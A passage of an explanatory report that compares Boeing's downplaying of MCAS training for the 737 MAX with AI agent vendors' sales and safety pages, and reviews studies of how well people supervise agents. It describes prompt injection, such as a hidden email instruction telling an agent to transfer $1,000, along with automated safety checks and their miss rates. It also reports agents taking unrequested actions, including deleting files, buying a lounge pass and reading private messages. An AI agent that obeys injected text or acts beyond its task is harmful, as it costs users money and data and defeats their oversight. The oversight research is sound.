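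FAA staff in the AEG resisted Boeing's effort to avoid simulator training. In May 2015 the AEG's manager sent a senior FAA official a memo listing six new systems that might require more training, three of which he singled out as possible reasons for simulator sessions. He added that it was "common practice" for manufacturers to ask for minimal training because of the cost to their customers. That November, Forkner wrote that it would be "a planet-killer for the MAX" to lose Level B over one of those systems, which warns pilots when the aircraft banks too steeply.

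The FAA eventually required no simulator training for any of the six systems, because it believed that Boeing had resolved its concerns. The AEG also had the aircraft flown in evaluation tests before it decided, so the outcome does not show that the regulator simply gave in to Boeing's persistence. But MCAS was not among the six. The AEG had little reason to worry about it, because Boeing had described it as acting only in an extreme test manoeuvre.

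### The change that the training group never heard about

On the morning of 30 March 2016, Leverkuhn and Teal approved a redesign that let MCAS act at much lower speeds. A little over three hours later, Forkner emailed the AEG to ask whether Boeing could remove MCAS from the flight manual and training material. The official who agreed to his request did not know about the redesign, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure could not establish whether Forkner knew about it.

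According to the facts Boeing admitted to the U.S. Department of Justice, MCAS could originally act only between about 60% and 80% of the speed of sound. The redesign lowered the bottom of that range to about 20%, so MCAS could also act during take-off and landing. Boeing told the FAA staff who judged whether the aircraft was safe to fly about the change, but not the AEG.

On 16 August 2016 the AEG provisionally approved Level B training. Forkner announced it to 40 colleagues under a subject line with five exclamation marks. One replied, delighted that a pilot could apparently stay away from the NG for 30 years and still jump into a MAX. The next month Boeing gave the technical pilots and training developers an award for their work on the course. The FAA estimated that a pilot could complete the course in about two hours, compared with 16 hours in Teal's target and ten in the Southwest contract.

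In November 2016, a technical pilot flying a MAX simulator found MCAS operating at low speed. Boeing calls him "Boeing Employee-1" in its admission, but he can be identified as Forkner because the committee attributes the same emails to him by name. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague replied that it wasn't a lie, because nobody had told them. A week later, Forkner asked the AEG to delete a reference to MCAS from its draft report, saying MCAS was "outside normal operating envelope", and he repeated the request in January. The AEG removed the reference, and in July 2017 it published a report that set Level B and did not mention MCAS.

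Boeing admitted that the two pilots had concealed what they knew in order to protect the Level B decision. Forkner made no such admission, and a federal jury in Texas acquitted him of wire fraud in March 2022. Boeing's admission binds the company but not its former employee, so his intentions remain unproven. The verdict does not change the fact more important to this subject, that the people setting the training requirement did not know how MCAS worked when they set it.

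### Airlines that asked for more

The FAA's decision set a minimum for US airlines. Foreign regulators could demand more, and any airline could choose to train its pilots beyond the minimum. Some considered doing so, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing tried hard to dissuade them.

In March 2017 a Boeing sales director passed on a customer's question about the cost of training. Forkner replied that there would be no simulator requirement: "Boeing will not allow that to happen." In June he told an airline that once the engines were running, the only difference in procedure was that the landing gear handle no longer had an "off" position. He wrote that Boeing did not understand what the airline would gain from a three-hour simulator session. The same week he complained to a colleague that Lion Air might want a simulator "because of their own stupidity".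 In December, after persuading another foreign airline to drop the idea of extra training, he boasted that he saved Boeing "a sick amount of $$$$".

These messages help to show whether sellers push light training or customers want it. Southwest clearly wanted it and put a price on it in the contract. The airlines that asked about simulators were leaning toward simulator training, and Boeing talked at least one of them out of it. Boeing's influence is easiest to see in that case, because the airline's own preference can't explain the result.

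Cost was probably not the only reason. If Forkner believed that the aircraft flew alike and that MCAS hardly mattered, he could have thought the extra session was a waste of money. But the airlines he was answering could not judge whether their pilots needed to practise an MCAS failure if they had never heard that MCAS could fail.

Leverkuhn and Teal said they knew nothing of these messages, and neither man supervised Forkner. Boeing apologised for the messages in January 2020 and called the language inconsistent with its values. Forkner also had a personal reason to worry about the target, having written in December 2014 that if the MAX lost Level B, the blame would be "thrown squarely on my shoulders". A company can make an employee eager to keep training requirements low without telling him to mislead anyone.

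### Boeing's defence

Boeing's managers argued that making the 737 NG and the MAX alike was safer. Leverkuhn gave the example of a pilot who flies an NG from Houston to Kansas City and then a MAX to Detroit. If the two handle differently, the pilot has to keep remembering which one he is in. Teal called the cost of differences training minor and described the matter as "a safety conversation". He also suggested that if a regulator had required more training, it would have meant Boeing had failed to meet its requirements for a safe aircraft.

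The point about similarity is sound, because habits from one aircraft can be dangerous in another, and matching controls would reduce that danger better than a longer course. But it does not justify keeping quiet about MCAS. A pilot who flies both aircraft in one day has even more need to know about a system that can force the nose down in only one of them. Teal's other remark is troubling, because if engineers treat a training requirement as proof that a design has failed, anyone who reports a training need is also reporting that their colleagues' work has failed.

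Boeing also denies that it hid MCAS. In a September 2020 letter to the committee, its lawyer wrote that employees had told the FAA, foreign regulators and customers about MCAS many times over several years, by name and as a "new" system. The committee accepts that Boeing provided this information. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation regulators, concluded that the FAA was "not completely unaware" of MCAS, but that the information was so fragmented and went to such disconnected groups that its implications were hard to recognise. Boeing could therefore disclose much about MCAS and still leave the AEG with a false picture.

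Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, offered a third defence when he testified in October 2019. He said Boeing wanted manuals to contain what pilots needed to fly the aircraft and no more than was useful. Manuals do become less useful as they grow, and pilots cannot learn how every component works. However, the employees who discussed the name in 2013 gave cost as their reason. The committee itself says it is difficult to know whether Boeing deceived people intentionally or showed poor judgement.

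The two official accounts differ on management's role. The U.S. Department of Justice stated that the misconduct was not pervasive, did not involve many employees, and had no help from senior management. The committee held that Forkner's tactics followed from an implied message from management that simulator training threatened the aircraft's profitability. Both accounts can be right, because prosecutors were asking the narrower question of who had made deceptive statements to the FAA. Senior managers could set the Level B target and reward the people who met it without knowing what anyone had told the AEG.

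### Would training have saved the flights?

After the crashes, Boeing and the FAA both pointed to the pilots. Muilenburg said that the crews had not "completely" followed procedures. Ali Bahrami, the FAA's head of aviation safety, told members of Congress in February 2019 that the Lion Air crash was a "one off" and attributed it to poor pilot performance. The Ethiopian crash came less than a month later. Blaming the pilots' skill fits badly with Boeing's earlier position that they needed only a short computer course. Robert Sumwalt, who chaired the US National Transportation Safety Board, argued that a manufacturer selling aircraft around the world has to make sure that pilots in all those places know how to operate them.

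The best evidence that knowledge could have helped comes from the flight before the Lion Air crash. On 28 October 2018, the same aircraft flew from Denpasar to Jakarta with a newly installed sensor that was off by 21 degrees. MCAS activated, several alerts came on, and the control column shook throughout the flight, falsely warning of a stall. An off-duty pilot in the spare cockpit seat told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser motor, and they landed safely. The next day, another crew faced the same fault without him and fought more than 20 MCAS activations before the aircraft crashed.

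That flight also shows that a crew could recover without any training on MCAS. After landing, the captain reported a problem but did not mention the shaking column or the switches the crew had used to regain control. A crew that knew about MCAS might have described the fault well enough for mechanics to find it.

Boeing's own later tests also suggest that pilots needed simulator training. In January 2019, three months after the Lion Air crash, the company still maintained that MCAS made no difference to the knowledge or skills pilots needed. In January 2020 it recommended simulator training for every MAX pilot. *The New York Times* reported that in recent simulator tests pilots had not been using the right procedures in emergencies. Boeing had by then redesigned MCAS, so it was recommending simulator training for a safer aircraft than the one it had sold without it. Its need to regain public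 trust could partly explain the decision, but the test results alone were a reason to recommend the training.

Written instructions alone did not prevent the second crash. On 6 November 2018, Boeing sent airlines a bulletin about false angle-of-attack readings. The bulletin did not name MCAS, but a message four days later described it. The Ethiopian flight crashed four months after that. We can't tell from one crash how many other crews the messages helped, but the crash suggests that practising a recovery may matter more than reading about it.

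Even a simulator requirement in 2016 might not have given pilots practice with an MCAS failure. The AEG would have designed the training around what it knew, and it thought that MCAS acted only in an extreme manoeuvre. Pilots might have spent their sessions on the bank-angle warning instead. The early simulators also had faults. In February 2018 a Boeing employee counted 180 discrepancy reports on the one near London's Gatwick Airport. Boeing later said that all its MAX simulators worked effectively and that these problems came early in their service.

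Even with good training, the design was dangerous. Every MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time, so a single bad reading could activate it. In December 2015 an Authorized Representative asked whether the system was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor. In June 2016 another employee assured a colleague that MCAS would shut down immediately if the reading was faulty, but it did not do so in either crash. Teal approved the design without knowing that MCAS used one sensor or that it could activate repeatedly.

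A cockpit alert was supposed to warn pilots when the two sensors disagreed. It did not work on more than 80% of the fleet, because Boeing's software had tied it to an optional display that most airlines had not bought. Boeing discovered this in August 2017 and decided to leave the fix for a later software update. A year later, it gave Lion Air a manual that still described the alert as working. Boeing and the FAA did not consider the alert critical to safety, but Indonesian investigators concluded that its absence had made the crew less aware of what was happening.

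Boeing has since changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to stop activating repeatedly. If it had done so from the start, one faulty sensor would probably not have brought down either aircraft, regardless of how little the pilots knew. Training would have improved the crews' chances in an emergency that better design could have prevented. Chesley Sullenberger, the retired airline captain who landed a jet on the Hudson River, told Congress that the original MCAS was "fatally flawed" and that pilots should first experience such emergencies in a simulator.

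In October 2022, a federal judge held that Boeing's conspiracy to defraud the FAA had "directly and proximately harmed" relatives and representatives of people who died in the crashes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*, an official history of the case. The ruling decided who counted as a victim under a crime victims' law, and no jury considered the question. It rejects the idea that the concealment was too remote from the crashes to matter, but it does not settle whether a simulator session would have saved either crew.

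An honest statement of the training need might also have led regulators to examine MCAS more closely. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that FAA technical staff who fully understood MCAS would probably have demanded a formal review of it, and that this review would probably have exposed the danger that the stabiliser could overpower the pilots' own controls. When a seller has to explain what users must be ready for, outsiders can ask why the product fails that way. Boeing made that question less likely by playing down the need for training.

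### The criminal case

In 2021, Boeing agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice to pay about $2.5 billion: $1.77 billion to airlines, $500 million to the victims' families and a penalty of $243.6 million. The penalty equalled what prosecutors said Boeing had saved by avoiding simulator training, and it was the lowest fine in the range under the sentencing guidelines. A fine equal to the gain deters a seller only if the seller is sure to be caught.

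In January 2020 Boeing put the wider cost of the crashes at $19 billion, according to a press report that the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure cites. Concealment that saved $243.6 million would have paid off on average only if the chance of such a disaster was below about 1.3%. Nobody appears to have made that calculation. The employees who dealt with training requirements had a target to meet that year, while any loss would fall on the whole company at some unknown date. Concern for reputation is a weaker safeguard when the people who make the claims don't weigh the risk to it.

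In May 2024 the department found that Boeing had breached the agreement by failing to set up a proper programme to prevent fraud. The two sides negotiated a guilty plea, but the judge rejected it that December. On 29 May 2025 they signed a non-prosecution agreement instead, and in November the judge granted the department's request to dismiss the charge. Boeing has to pay about $1.1 billion and carry out reforms, and ch-aviation reports that the company avoids prosecution only while it complies.

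Some of the victims' families appealed. On 31 March 2026, three judges of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court in New Orleans, ruled against them. The judges held that the challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had ended that agreement, that the Justice Department had not violated the families' right to be consulted about the new one, and that the court had no power to review the dismissal itself. The ruling left the $1.1 billion settlement in place (Bloomberg Law, *Appeals Court Denies Bid to Revive Boeing Criminal Case*, 2026). The families then asked the full court to review the decision, arguing that it let corporate defendants escape through a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*, 2026). The court refused on 22 May, and its ruling took effect on 18 June (U.S. Department of Justice).

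No jury has heard the charge against Boeing. The company's own admission is the strongest evidence of the concealment. The only related trial, Forkner's, ended in an acquittal.

### A case chosen for its outcome

Investigators examined Boeing's files because two aircraft had crashed. If asking for minimal training is common practice, as the AEG's manager wrote, then many manufacturers must have made such requests for aircraft that pilots went on to fly safely, and some of those requests were presumably justified. No one has collected comparable records about them, so the MAX records can show how a commercial target changed what a seller told people about training, but not how often that happens. The investigators also quoted the most revealing messages they found, and the thousands of routine ones might leave a milder impression.

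The MAX also differed from most products because a regulator set the minimum training. Boeing had an incentive to influence an official decision that would apply to every US airline, and customers could take Level B as the FAA's judgement as well as Boeing's. Where no regulator sets a minimum, a seller can mislead only the buyer, who has no equivalent of the FAA's AEG to object on their behalf. The AEG's objections did not prevent the MAX crashes, though Congress tightened the certification rules at the end of 2020.

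The MAX pilots were also unusually well-trained users. They held licences, practised emergencies regularly and already knew the older 737, so the dispute was about adding a few hours to years of training. A company selling office software may have users who have never supervised an automated system, although most of those users' mistakes will not be fatal.

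## What AI vendors tell buyers and what they ask of users

No regulator sets a minimum standard, so a company buying an AI agent depends heavily on what the vendor publishes about it. Vendors write sales and launch pages for prospective buyers, and help and safety pages for existing users. If vendors play down the skill that supervision takes, their sales pages are likely to make supervision sound easier than their safety pages do.

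### What vendors advertise agents for

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, studied how companies advertise AI agents and how first-time users experience them. ("Johnny" is researchers' stock name for a non-technical user.) They gathered 102 commercial agents from a Google Cloud list of AI uses, two online product directories and their own searches. They excluded tools for specialists, such as Cursor, a code editor for software engineers, but kept Lovable, which builds apps and websites for people who can't program.

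Two of the researchers read the vendors' descriptions and sorted the advertised uses into three categories. Orchestration agents operate other software for the user, as Salesforce's Agentforce does. Creation agents produce documents in a set format, such as slide decks or websites. Insight agents gather and condense information, as the search tool Perplexity does. *Why Johnny can't use agents* (2026), the version of the paper presented at a conference that May, counts 31 orchestration agents, 33 creation agents and 87 insight agents. Many agents fall into more than one category.

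These categories call for different amounts of supervision. A user can check a slide deck or a research summary before anyone relies on it, but an orchestration agent may send an email or change a record before the user can check it. By the researchers' count, vendors advertised fewer than a third of the agents for orchestration. The researchers coded what vendors said agents could do, not what they said about training, so we can't tell from the review how many vendors promise a product that needs no training.

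### Thirty-one beginners and two agents

The researchers then watched 31 people use two general-purpose agents, OpenAI's Operator and a rival, Manus. None of the participants had used an agent before, though 20 of them used generative AI daily or almost daily. Each participant attempted two tasks, with 20 minutes for each, and thought aloud while working. The tasks came from a set of three: plan a three-day holiday with flights and accommodation, make slides for a ten-minute talk, or budget $2,000 for personal or professional development. The researchers had checked beforehand that all three were simple and doable.

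Participants generally succeeded at their tasks and liked the agents. They rated the agents on the System Usability Scale, a standard questionnaire scored from 0 to 100.

| Task | Operator | Manus |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday planning | 88.8 | 78.0 |
| Budgeting | 84.2 | 71.2 |
| Slide making | 69.8 | 90.6 |

These results support the claim that beginners can quickly get something useful from an agent. One participant thought the slides Manus produced would have taken "days or weeks" to compile by hand. But participants rated the agents generously even when they hadn't completed the task, so high ratings don't mean they supervised the agents well.

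Shome and colleagues identified five barriers.

- Participants could not predict what an agent would do with a request. Some hesitated to send one at all, which the researchers call "prompt gambling".
- The agents started work, or asked participants to sign in to accounts, before giving them any reason for trust.
- The agents suited people who wanted to hand over the whole job, and frustrated people who wanted to shape it or pause it along the way.
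- The agents produced more text than people could follow. One participant couldn't tell whether log entries such as "clicking element" were jargon or a sign of trouble.
- The agents often failed to recognise that they were stuck, and repeated the same failed steps.

The most important result for supervision is that many users did not realise when Operator had failed. Fourteen of the 31 users met at least one operational error, and Operator generally froze without showing an error message. "I didn't realize it was failing," said one, who blamed their own unfamiliarity with the platform. Others blamed the website or their computer's security settings. They kept rewording their requests until the interviewer stepped in, help that an office worker using an agent alone would not have.

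If beginners miss a frozen screen, which is a fairly visible failure, they will probably also miss a wrong deletion in the middle of a long run. Still, some participants did catch mistakes. One noticed that Manus had invented courses, and another doubted a rental car price of $10 a day, which took no knowledge of AI agents.

The study had no trained group, so it doesn't show whether a course would have helped. The researchers' six recommendations all concern the design of agents. For example, agents should agree a plan with the user before starting and should recognise their own limits. The participants were all in the United States and mostly used AI often, so less experienced staff might struggle more. But the study covers only people's first hour with these products, which date from 2025. OpenAI has since retired Operator as a separate product, and agents have improved a great deal, so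 the error count is a poor guide to today's failure rates.

### An easy start

Anthropic's Claude Cowork and OpenAI's ChatGPT Work are current agents for office work. Both use a person's files and connected apps and can keep working while that person is away.

Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026), the January launch announcement, offered "a simpler way for anyone" to do what programmers were already doing with the company's coding agent, Claude Code. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic's sales page, *Claude Cowork*, had the slogan "Say what, not how" and promised that a buyer could hand off a first task "in minutes". OpenAI made a similar pitch when it launched its own agent on 9 July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) called ChatGPT Work "powerful out of the box for all kinds of work" and said it could take on entire workflows from a single request.

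These claims are about operating an agent, and the experience of the 31 beginners suggests that they are largely true. Neither company claims on these pages that people can supervise its agent without training, and neither gives a number of training hours. Instead, they promise control. In November, OpenAI's sales page, *ChatGPT Work*, offered finished work "while your team stays in control".

Users of both products can follow the agent's progress, redirect it and approve important actions. These controls help only users who notice a problem and understand it, which are two of the conditions Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight. A buyer could easily take "in control" as a promise about what staff will be able to do, but the vendor can vouch only for the controls.

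Cowork is also the kind of product whose sales should benefit most from a claim that users need little training. Anthropic charges teams of up to 150 people $20 per person a month, or $240 a year. Four hours of training would cost the same per person at $60 an hour, the rate in the earlier purchase example.

### Where the safety advice conflicts with the sales pitch

In its January announcement for Cowork, Anthropic warned alongside the sales pitch that Claude could delete local files if instructed to and might misinterpret an instruction. It recommended precautions, "particularly while you learn how it works", and so acknowledged that users have something to learn. Anthropic gives fuller advice on its help page *Use Claude Cowork safely*. The 24 November version of that page conflicts with the December sales page in two places.

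Anthropic gives conflicting advice about which files to share with Claude. On its sales page, it suggests that finance staff hand over recurring accounting work by pointing Claude at a folder of "regional exports and budget files". On its safety page, it tells users to avoid granting access to sensitive local files, "like financial documents". Some budget files may not be sensitive, but an accounts department that strictly followed the safety advice would have trouble using the product as advertised.

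Anthropic's sales page and safety page also conflict on when Claude can delete files without asking. On the sales page, Anthropic promises, "Deleting anything needs your approval." According to the safety page, this protection does not cover computer use, the feature that lets Claude click and type in the programs on a user's screen. Through an approved program, Claude can also delete files outside the folders the user has connected.

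Anthropic advertises that Cowork keeps working after the user closes the laptop. For such unattended work, the company advises users to start with low-risk scheduled tasks, avoid scheduling anything that sends messages or makes purchases, and check the results after each run. These conditions qualify the advertised claim but don't contradict it. The main example on the sales page, a weekly marketing presentation, mostly fits the advice.

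OpenAI's material shows a similar difference. At the July launch, OpenAI said ChatGPT could use a person's computer "in the background", clicking, typing and moving files. *Computer Use*, OpenAI's guidance on the same feature in its coding agent, Codex, advises people to give the agent one app or task at a time and to stay present for anything involving accounts, payments or privacy. Users who have to watch a background task save much less time than a buyer might expect.

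### Asking office workers to spot an attack

In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, document or web page, and an agent that reads them may obey them as if they came from its user. Anthropic's example is an email with instructions for Claude to transfer $1,000. The company trains its models to resist such attacks and scans incoming content for them, but it also asks users to "monitor Claude for suspicious actions that may indicate prompt injection".

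On the day Cowork launched, the programmer Simon Willison objected to this request in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* (2026). He did not think it was "fair to tell regular non-programmer users" to look out for such signs. Anthropic had designed Cowork for people who don't program, then asked them to recognise a kind of attack that many had probably never heard of. The request was still on the safety page in November.

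Willison also credited Anthropic with honesty, because no vendor can guarantee that its filters will stop every future attack. He admitted to running Claude Code with its permission checks turned off, although he knew that an attack could then cause havoc, which suggests that expertise alone doesn't make people careful.

Anthropic tells users to watch for Claude opening files or websites they never mentioned, going beyond the task, or discussing something unrelated. An office worker could learn that list in a short lesson but would find it harder to apply. Anthropic says that users "shouldn't expect to validate every individual command", and someone who has handed Claude two years of invoices may not know which files the job requires.

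The list also would not have helped the purchasing worker from the opening example. The agent deleted a folder because the worker had asked it to clear out duplicates, so it stayed within its task. Cowork's deletion prompt would have been more useful, since the agent would normally have needed the worker's approval before deleting the folder. Even then, the worker would have had to know, or find out, that the legal team was using it.

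OpenAI gives similar warnings. Users of ChatGPT agent, which replaced Operator, have to watch it work on certain sensitive sites, and OpenAI says that its safeguards "don't eliminate all risks" and that monitoring remains important. It also labels some features "Elevated risk" and says people should turn them on only if they understand the risks. Its chief executive warned the public about ChatGPT agent when it was new, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns users not to trust ChatGPT agent*.

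Unlike Boeing, which asked the FAA to let it leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, Anthropic and OpenAI publish their agents' main weaknesses where any buyer can read them. A buyer who reads only the sales page may still underestimate the work involved, but could correct that with an afternoon's reading.

### Fewer approvals, the same responsibility

Vendors are also changing how often users have to make a decision. Anthropic's November 2026 help page *Get started with Claude Cowork* describes three modes. In Manual, Claude waits for the user's approval before it acts. In Auto, an automated check reviews most actions and blocks those it classifies as unsafe. In Skip, Claude acts without either safeguard, except when using tools the user has set to always require approval.

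Auto mode, which uses an automated check to reduce approval prompts, is a sensible response to approval fatigue. Anthropic is making it the default for individuals and smaller teams, while large organisations on its Enterprise plan mostly start in Manual mode. Smaller customers are less likely to have security staff, so users with less expert help will see fewer prompts. That could still be safer if the automated check catches more risky actions than a tired user would. Anthropic acknowledges that the check "can miss risky actions" and that "no mode replaces your judgment".

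Anthropic made the same change earlier in Claude Code. By default, Claude Code originally asked before every file change and command, so a developer couldn't start a large task and walk away, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. When Anthropic introduced the automated check as a preview, it said that some risky actions might get through and recommended using it only in isolated environments, where mistakes do less damage. It has since made Auto the default.

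On its security page for Claude Code, Anthropic makes users "responsible for reviewing proposed code and commands for safety before approval". This responsibility is clear when the agent asks first, but in Auto mode, a command that passes the check runs without the user's approval, and it is hard to see how the user could review it beforehand. Anthropic also holds Cowork users responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf, including scheduled tasks that run while they are asleep.

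Mistral, a French AI company, relies more on the user. Its *Safety and approvals* describes the company's office agent, Work, as "built for delegation with supervision". The agent stops for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system. Mistral promises that nothing important happens in a connected tool "without you signing off on it". But asking before every change can cause approval fatigue, so users have to stay alert through many prompts. Cowork users in Auto have to notice problems without being prompted.

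### What vendors teach

Vendors educate users as well as warn them. OpenAI lists user education among its defences against prompt injection, alongside automated monitoring and tests by outside experts. It runs a *ChatGPT Work* course with live and recorded workshops. Its rollout programme for companies includes practice on real workflows and separate guidance for executives and for "Champions", the staff who help colleagues get started. It has also published a guide for large customers' security, legal and IT staff, *Workspace agents security overview* (2026).

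Some of this teaching covers supervision. In *Get started with ChatGPT Work*, a webinar guide published by OpenAI's training academy in August, Stegall (2026) writes, "Finished work still needs human review", a useful correction to a sales page that promises "finished work". Stegall tells users to check facts, calculations, sources and judgement. In one exercise, they pick a prominent number in a presentation, ask the agent where it came from, then open the source and verify it. Stegall also advises beginners to choose a task they already understand and that is small enough to check carefully.

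That last piece of advice is especially good because people who know what the right answer looks like can see where the agent goes wrong. This gives them the feedback Bainbridge thought working knowledge depends on. OpenAI gave the same advice when it launched the product.

But the exercises mostly teach people to check the result, and checking the result would not have revealed the purchasing worker's deleted folder. Stegall also suggests that users who are happy with one run of a daily briefing should schedule it for every weekday. An agent that made a serious mistake in one briefing out of 20 would pass a single trial 95% of the time, then produce about one bad briefing a month.

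Vendors publish short learning times. Several of OpenAI's walkthroughs take six or seven minutes, and one takes 15. Anthropic lists its introduction to workflows and habits, *The Claude Cowork product guide* (2026), as a five-minute read. A few minutes may well be enough to learn a feature, but a buyer cannot tell from these figures how long it takes to learn to supervise the AI competently.

A vendor can offer a course that few people take. The academy's written guides for marketing, sales, data and finance teams each showed between 748 and about 1,700 views. In July, OpenAI said that more than a million people were using Codex for work other than software development. Many of them may have learned from webinars, colleagues or their employers' courses, so the view counts do not measure how many users have had training. But the counts suggest that a deployer shouldn't assume its staff have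 found the vendor's material on their own.

### Why web pages can't reveal a motive

Almost all products sound easier to use in their advertising than in their manuals, so the extra warnings on AI vendors' help pages are weak evidence that the vendors are hiding a need for training. The conflicts over budget files and deletion are better evidence, because in those cases the sales page could lead a buyer to make a specific mistake. However, those conflicts involve only one product, and a handful of products from three companies can't show what the whole industry does.

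Safety pages are also an imperfect measure of how much training users need. Nobody has shown that people who follow the vendor's advice catch enough errors. A vendor may ask for more vigilance than the product requires because a warning could help it in a later legal dispute. It may also ask for too little if it has never tested how well ordinary office workers manage with the product.

The causes of the conflicts are equally uncertain. A marketing team may have decided that mentioning limits on computer use would put buyers off. It may also have written "deleting anything" before another team added a feature that the promise didn't cover, or it may have wanted a short sentence. Investigators could choose between such explanations at Boeing because they had employees' messages about how a new name would affect training costs. For Cowork, the equivalent evidence would be earlier drafts of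 the sales page, the reasons for each change, and any tests Anthropic ran on how well beginners supervise it.

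## Experiments on whether people catch an AI agent's errors

Vendors ask users to review what agents do, and several experiments have measured how well people do this. The largest appears in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm. The testers did coding work in an environment built for the study, and knew they were being evaluated but not what for. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The firm recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

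The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), while auto mode's automated check blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

As the right-hand column shows, the testers refused only six of the 116 dangerous commands that the software check let through. Using the testers as a second check would have raised detection from 89.0% to 89.6%.

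About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who had already answered 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue would produce this difference, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two figures compare different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. Fatigue also can't be the main reason testers missed the command, because five in six missed it even early in a session.

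The testers were not working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose. A developer who might lose a week's work could read the prompts more carefully, though Claude Code's real users approve 97% of them. Anthropic also benefits from the result, since fewer interruptions let its agent work for longer. The company reports that business customers who adopted Auto mode ship about 25% more code changes. A check that blocked everything would have scored 100%, and the study does not report how many safe commands this one blocked. In an earlier test, though, the check wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from employees' sessions, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

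The study's most important limitation here is that it did not vary the testers' training. It shows that people review badly, but the last step of the argument about vendors also requires evidence that better preparation would have helped, which the study does not provide.

### Office workers and plain descriptions

People outside the software industry did far better in another experiment. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 of them supervised a simulated agent through a scripted day of email, an airport trip and the paperwork afterwards. Of the 18 actions the agent proposed, 11 were necessary and seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Participants who had to approve or refuse every action blocked 59.6% of the unrequested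 ones.

Some of the actions they approved were hardly mistakes. Thirty of the 34 people in this group let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. Excluding that action, the group blocked 68% of the rest. But 12 of the 34 let the agent delete the timesheet.

Yan's participants had an easier job than Anthropic's testers. More than a third of their prompts should have been refused, so they had constant reason to stay alert, and the session took only about 11 minutes. Yan also described each action in plain language, including the recipient or the amount of money. Real prompts are often less helpful. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 reports of agents damaging files, found 31 cases involving approval prompts that gave the user too little information. For example, a request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but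 approving it authorises whatever that script contains. A course could teach people to open the script first, but they wouldn't need the course if the prompt listed the files about to change.

Yan tested two other arrangements. In one, an AI model reviewed all 18 actions first, allowed eight and passed ten to the user, including all seven unrequested ones. Participants had fewer prompts to answer, yet they blocked only 53.9% of the unrequested actions. This shows that a safeguard can flag every questionable action and still fail if the user approves them. It doesn't show that cutting prompts is useless, because 18 prompts may be too few to tire anyone.

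In the other arrangement, participants set their own rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked just 40% of the unrequested actions. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions individually, and they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited extra people for this group after the random assignment, so the comparison is slightly less reliable. Even so, giving users more settings did not make up for poor judgement about individual actions.

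### What successful reviewers did

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, recorded in detail how 36 people with at least basic Python skills supervised a coding agent. Each person completed six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, failed the visible tests in two, and passed the tests but contained a hidden defect in two. In one billing task, for instance, the agent ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example would not reveal this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

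Participants fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which results were available. They went beyond the compulsory tests in 65 cases, but examined a risk specific to the task in only 40. They produced evidence of the defect in 35 cases and recognised it as a defect in 30. In many of the remaining cases, they reran an old example or asked the agent to check its own work. These checks followed the instruction that the purchasing worker's manager gave, to "check its work", but participants learned nothing from them.

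They also didn't know that they had failed, and in 34 of the 43 misses they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. A deployer therefore can't find out who needs training by asking staff how well they are coping. Time spent on the task was a better sign of a miss. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it, although part of the difference must be the time taken by the repair itself.

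Beginners in Python fixed 17% of hidden defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. The experiment included only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the percentages are imprecise, but the pattern suggests that knowledge of the subject helps more than familiarity with the AI product.

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists with a wide range of experience to rate 50 mammograms, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

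| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the AI system's suggestions were right, radiologists' experience made little difference to their accuracy. A buyer who saw only those cases would have concluded that the system needed no expert to supervise it. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists were correct more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they still misread over half of the mammograms.

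### Letting people see the system fail

Experience takes years, so deployers need to know whether a few hours of training can have a similar effect. In 2008, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested one method with 24 people who ran a simulated industrial process. An automated aid diagnosed faults and recommended what to do, and some participants were exposed to rare failures of the aid during training. The researchers measured complacency by how much of the available information each person checked before trusting a diagnosis. Participants who had seen the aid fail were significantly less complacent, though the training did not eliminate complacency.

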